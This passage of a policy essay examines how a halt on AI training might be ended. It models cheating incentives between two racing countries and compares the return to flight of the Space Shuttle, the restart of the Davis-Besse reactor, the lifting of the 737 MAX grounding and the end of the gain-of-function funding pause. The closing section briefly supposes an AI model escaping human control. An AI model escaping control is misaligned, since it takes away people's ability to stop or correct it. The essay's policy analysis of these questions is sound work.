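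The danger of racing can weaken the agreement too. When Gan assumes that a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the figure from his larger model, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather stay paused than race too. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. Under this assumption, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

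Writing the resumption conditions early would let the parties raise the cap together if safety research succeeded quickly, before cheating became too tempting, though it wouldn't stop computing power from growing. Some other terms can extend the pause itself. If both countries promise to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, this extends the pause from 18.9 months to 25.5. The parties would need to include that promise in the original treaty, even if they wrote the tests for resuming training later.

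## How have rare halts been lifted in other fields?

Finke found no treaty whose parties had agreed in advance that it would end once it achieved its purpose. National agencies have more experience lifting halts on dangerous activities. Since 2003, American officials have had to decide when to fly the Space Shuttle again after an accident, restart a corroded nuclear reactor, let the Boeing 737 MAX carry passengers after two crashes, and resume funding for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. These decisions are rare and a mistake could kill many people, so they are useful comparisons for a decision to end an AI pause.

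### The Space Shuttle

The shuttle Columbia broke apart over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the external fuel tank and made a hole in the heat shield on the left wing. NASA, the US space agency, grounded its three remaining shuttles.

About seven months later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board set the conditions for flying again. It made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight, according to the Return to Flight Task Group's *Executive Summary* (2005). Spaceflight Now reported that Sean O'Keefe, then head of NASA, said the agency would follow them to the letter. NASA also set up the task group, an outside panel led by former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to check whether it had.

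Some of the 15 recommendations worked like rules. For example, the devices that caught bolts from the booster rockets had a safety factor of 0.956 instead of the required 1.4, and engineers could test whether a new design reached 1.4. Other recommendations needed judgment. The board wanted NASA's schedule to match its resources, but recognised that nobody could measure the point at which schedule pressure became harmful.

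In June 2005, the task group found that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations for returning the shuttle to flight. The other three were unmet because the tank still shed debris that could cripple a shuttle, NASA had not toughened the heat shield enough, and astronauts had no reliable way to repair the shield in orbit.

The task group asked whether NASA had met the intent of each recommendation, which could give a different result from a literal reading. The board had asked NASA to begin an aggressive programme to eliminate debris from the tank. NASA had begun one, but the task group counted the recommendation as unmet because debris kept coming off.

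NASA also wrote a faulty rule of its own during the halt. It gave the tank's engineers limits on how much debris the tank could shed, and the engineers met those limits. Others later found that the limits didn't match the impacts a shuttle could withstand, an error Diver would call misspecification.

The task group had no power to stop a launch, and insisted that only NASA could decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. *NASA Fails to Fully Meet Final Return to Flight Recommendations* reported that Covey said he would have no concern about flying on the next shuttle. Engineers couldn't say precisely how dangerous ice from the tank would be, but Spaceflight Now reported that senior managers agreed to accept the risk. SpaceNews reported that the final decision lay with Michael Griffin, who had replaced O'Keefe.

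The shuttle Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, almost 30 months after the Columbia accident and after NASA had spent more than $1 billion on returning to flight. A large piece of foam broke off the tank, though from a different part than the foam that had fatally damaged Columbia. It missed Discovery and the crew landed safely, but NASA suspended further flights, and the next shuttle did not launch until July 2006.

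The resumption was probably unsafe even though nobody was hurt. NASA stopped flying as soon as managers learned about the foam, which suggests they would not have accepted the risk if they had known its true size. The task group had identified the danger a month earlier. After the flight, some of its members criticised NASA's work in personal observations attached to the final report, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*.

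In NASA's defence, it learned something from the flight that it had not learned on the ground. It had publicly called the first two missions test flights, partly to assess the modified tank, and had added cameras that could show what fell off. But the task group noted that NASA had planned the missions as much to service the International Space Station as to run tests.

### The Davis-Besse reactor

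The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made its first mistake at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, by letting the reactor keep running. In August 2001, after inspectors found cracked nozzles in the lids of other reactors, the NRC told operators to inspect their own by the end of the year or justify waiting. An inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for March 2002, and the NRC let it wait until mid-February.

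GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the process behind this decision lacked credibility. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it used its guidance on changing a plant's licence and mostly failed to document how it did so. The NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, but still exceeded the level it generally accepts. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for such decisions, and the NRC disagreed.

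The NRC had also received false information. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about whether the plant was safe to run. In March 2002, workers inspecting the reactor found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid. Only a thin lining, not designed to hold the pressure, was keeping the coolant in.

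The NRC was better prepared to restart a reactor than to shut one down. It had a standing procedure for plants in long shutdowns, under which an oversight panel reviews the plant and lists the conditions for restarting. The procedure also sets who takes part in the decision, and a later edition (NRC 2006) requires another senior official to agree with the regional administrator on whether to restart. Before the accident, the NRC had written down how to make the decision but not the conditions this plant would have to meet.

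The NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) describes how the agency set the conditions for restarting the plant. On 13 March 2002, the NRC listed six things FirstEnergy had to do first, such as finding the cause of the damage. The NRC panel issued a longer checklist that August and updated it three times. The final version, from July 2003, had 31 items. Some, such as a leak test of the containment building, were close to rules, while others, such as the effectiveness of efforts to improve the organisation, were standards.

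The panel also asked NRC staff whether they had concerns about restarting and added any concerns to a separate list of issues to resolve (Grobe, 2004, *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*). This gave the panel a way to deal with problems missing from the checklist.

The NRC closed all 31 items before it approved the restart on 8 March 2004, but it closed some before FirstEnergy had fixed everything. For example, inspectors still found deficiencies in the company's system for identifying and correcting problems. They judged that the plant could restart anyway, and the company promised further improvements.

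FirstEnergy had expected the repairs to delay the restart by 60 to 90 days, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Instead, the plant stayed shut for almost 25 months. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reports that the company spent about $605 million on a new lid, other modifications and replacement power. This averages about $800,000 per day of the shutdown.

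About a day after restarting, the plant had to shut down again because two types of valves had failed. In *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown*, a statement for the campaign group Public Citizen, Hauter (2004) complained that nobody had found these faults earlier. The checklist did not name the valves, though it had a general item on whether the plant's systems were ready.

The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) reports a more serious fault in 2010, when inspectors found flaws in 24 nozzles in the replacement lid. The lid had met the engineering code when FirstEnergy installed it, but it had run slightly hotter than expected, and its metal probably had a poor internal structure. The NRC let the plant return to service but required another new lid in 2011.

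Nobody can expect a reactor to run for years without faults, so these don't prove that the NRC was wrong to allow the restart. Because the NRC had required inspections to continue, inspectors found the damaged nozzles before they caused an accident. The NRC had also ordered annual independent assessments of the company's work for five years. Its *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* counts 20 of these assessments and says the agency continued its own extra inspections through 2009.

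### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators had grounded the plane worldwide by 13 March 2019 (AIAA, *737 Max Cleared to Fly by FAA*, 2020).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had detailed safety rules for new aircraft, and it had certified the MAX under them before the plane first carried passengers. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. As at Davis-Besse, the regulator lacked important information that the company had.

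During the grounding, the FAA worked out the specific conditions for flying again. It published a preliminary summary in August 2020 (FAA, 2020). Aviation authorities from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union then spent nine days reviewing the proposed pilot training, and the FAA invited public comments on the result until 2 November.

Steve Dickson, the head of the FAA, lifted the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) calls it the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. In January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion.

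Dickson's decision depended on judgment, but it produced a rule in the form of an FAA directive, issued the same day, that listed the required design changes and training. AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reports that airlines couldn't resume flights at once, because the FAA still had to approve each American airline's training programme. According to an FAA timeline, inspectors also had to review each plane that Boeing had built during the grounding.

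This combination fits Kaplow's analysis, since regulators had to judge the new design only once but check hundreds of aircraft built to it. Similarly, a body that lifted an AI pause could use judgment to decide which safeguards were good enough and then write a rule for checking that every developer had them.

Other countries decided separately. The European Union cleared the plane in January 2021 with some extra requirements, while China waited until that December to approve its own list of changes. The vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let the slower country prolong a gap like this for as long as it wanted.

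The repaired software has not caused another fatal crash. But in January 2024, a panel blew out of a different version of the MAX in flight because Boeing had not replaced the bolts that held it in place. The FAA grounded many of those planes for inspection. The 2020 conditions focused on the known design fault and did not fix Boeing's wider problems with manufacturing quality.

### Gain-of-function research

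Some scientists modify viruses to learn which mutations would make them more infectious or deadly. This work, one kind of gain-of-function research, could help people prepare for a pandemic, but it could also cause one if a modified virus escaped. Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on 'gain-of-function' studies* describes how accidents at federal laboratories led the US government to review this work. In October 2014, the government announced a pause on funding for certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

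Officials announced at the start that this pause would last until broad deliberation led the government to adopt a new policy on the research. Anyone could check whether a new policy existed, but the condition set no requirements for what the policy contained or how safe the research had to be.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a review framework on 19 December 2017, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is part of HHS, lifted the pause on funding gain-of-function research the same day (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). The pause had lasted 38 months. Its main harm was delayed research, which is hard to value in dollars.

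The framework set up a review for each project likely to involve an especially dangerous modified virus, rather than declaring the research safe in general. According to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017), independent experts assess the project's safety, ethics, risks and benefits before HHS considers it. The project's benefits must justify its risks, and there must be no safer method that would work as well. These are standards, so the government replaced a simple ban with case-by-case judgment.

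CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts involved in the discussions welcomed the framework, though some said it left important questions open, such as how scientists should publish dangerous findings. HHS's page on the framework lists only three projects that the department had reviewed. Two had begun before the pause and been subject to it.

Critics later objected to how officials used their discretion. In 2019, it emerged that HHS had approved two bird-flu projects without announcing it, and outside scientists complained that they couldn't see who had reviewed the projects or why the projects had passed. In 2023, GAO found that the framework didn't explain clearly enough which projects NIH should send to HHS. The small number of reviews could therefore mean either that few projects were dangerous or that NIH interpreted the criteria narrowly.

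Federal officials announced a replacement policy in 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to write another policy. The second halt therefore had a condition similar to the first.

None of the three projects HHS reviewed is known to have caused an accident, but that doesn't show the department was right to approve any of them.

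### When officials wrote the conditions

| Halt | Condition for ending it | When officials wrote it | Form | Who decided | Length | Cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | 15 recommendations, then acceptance of the remaining risk | During the halt | Mixed checklist, then a standard | NASA | 30 months | Over $1 billion | More foam loss and a second halt |
| Davis-Besse | 31-item checklist and reasonable assurance of safety | Procedure before, checklist during | Mixed checklist | NRC | 25 months | About $605 million | Valve faults within a day, flawed nozzles in 2010 |
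| 737 MAX | Approved design changes and pilot training | General safety rules before, specific conditions during | A judgment that produced a rule | FAA, for the United States | 20 months | Over $18 billion, by Boeing's estimate | No repeat of the software crashes, but later manufacturing faults |
| Gain-of-function funding | Adoption of a new policy | Condition at the start, policy during | A checkable condition that led to a standard | HHS and NIH | 38 months | Delayed research | Disputes over secrecy and scope, then a new halt in 2025 |

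In all four cases, officials wrote the most important details after the halt began. They had some procedures and general safety requirements beforehand, but they needed an investigation or a public debate to work out what to require in each case.

Restart conditions written earlier might have missed the problem. In 1993, the NRC and the nuclear industry considered whether leaking nozzles could badly corrode a reactor's lid, and concluded that somebody would probably notice the leak first. If the NRC had written a detailed restart checklist then, it would have had little reason to include many of the items that mattered in 2004.

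Writing the conditions late did not always prolong the halt. At Davis-Besse, the panel last updated the conditions eight months before the restart, while repairs and inspections continued. The gain-of-function pause lasted until officials produced the policy. An AI pause would be more like Davis-Besse if safety research took longer than writing the conditions, and more like the gain-of-function pause if researchers had to wait for governments to agree.

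### How officials used the checklists

Only NASA resumed an activity after an outside group found that the agency had not met some of the listed conditions. The NRC closed every item on its list, but several items allowed it to judge an imperfect result good enough. The FAA used judgment to write its directive and then applied it to individual aircraft.

NASA's list was still useful even though managers went ahead without meeting all of it, because anyone could read which three recommendations NASA had not met, and why. Korobkin's point that mistakes are easier to see under a rule seems right here, but nobody outside the agency had the authority to correct this one. NASA wanted to fly and also decided whether flying was safe, much as OpenAI judged its own readiness to resume training in 2026. The NRC and the FAA, by contrast, regulated the companies that wanted to restart, though both had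 previously relied on misleading information from those companies.

We can't infer from these four cases how often officials end up relying on judgment instead of checklists, because all four are well-known American halts that ended. A halt that officials never lifted might be a better example of needless delay. We also don't know what would have happened if NASA had waited for a safer tank or the NRC had used a stricter list.

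### How an AI pause would differ

The shuttle, the reactor and the aircraft had known faults. Engineers could test how much damage debris did to a heat shield, inspect a corroded reactor lid or change the software that had pushed a plane's nose down. They also had years of experience with similar machines. Developers trying to control a far more capable AI model might not know which part to repair and might have no earlier model similar enough to test.

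Officials could also stop again if resuming proved to be a mistake. NASA halted shuttle flights again after one launch, and FirstEnergy shut its reactor down again after about a day. Developers might not be able to stop again if an AI model escaped human control, so a condition that was good enough for restarting a shuttle program or a reactor may be too weak for lifting an AI pause.

The gain-of-function pause is the most similar of the four to an AI pause, because no single repair would have made the research safe. It ended when officials adopted a process for reviewing projects. Governments could similarly end an AI pause by setting up a system for approving large training runs, even if researchers had learned nothing new about controlling the models. If the parties want training to stay halted until that knowledge exists, their condition has to require evidence of it as well as a new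 policy.
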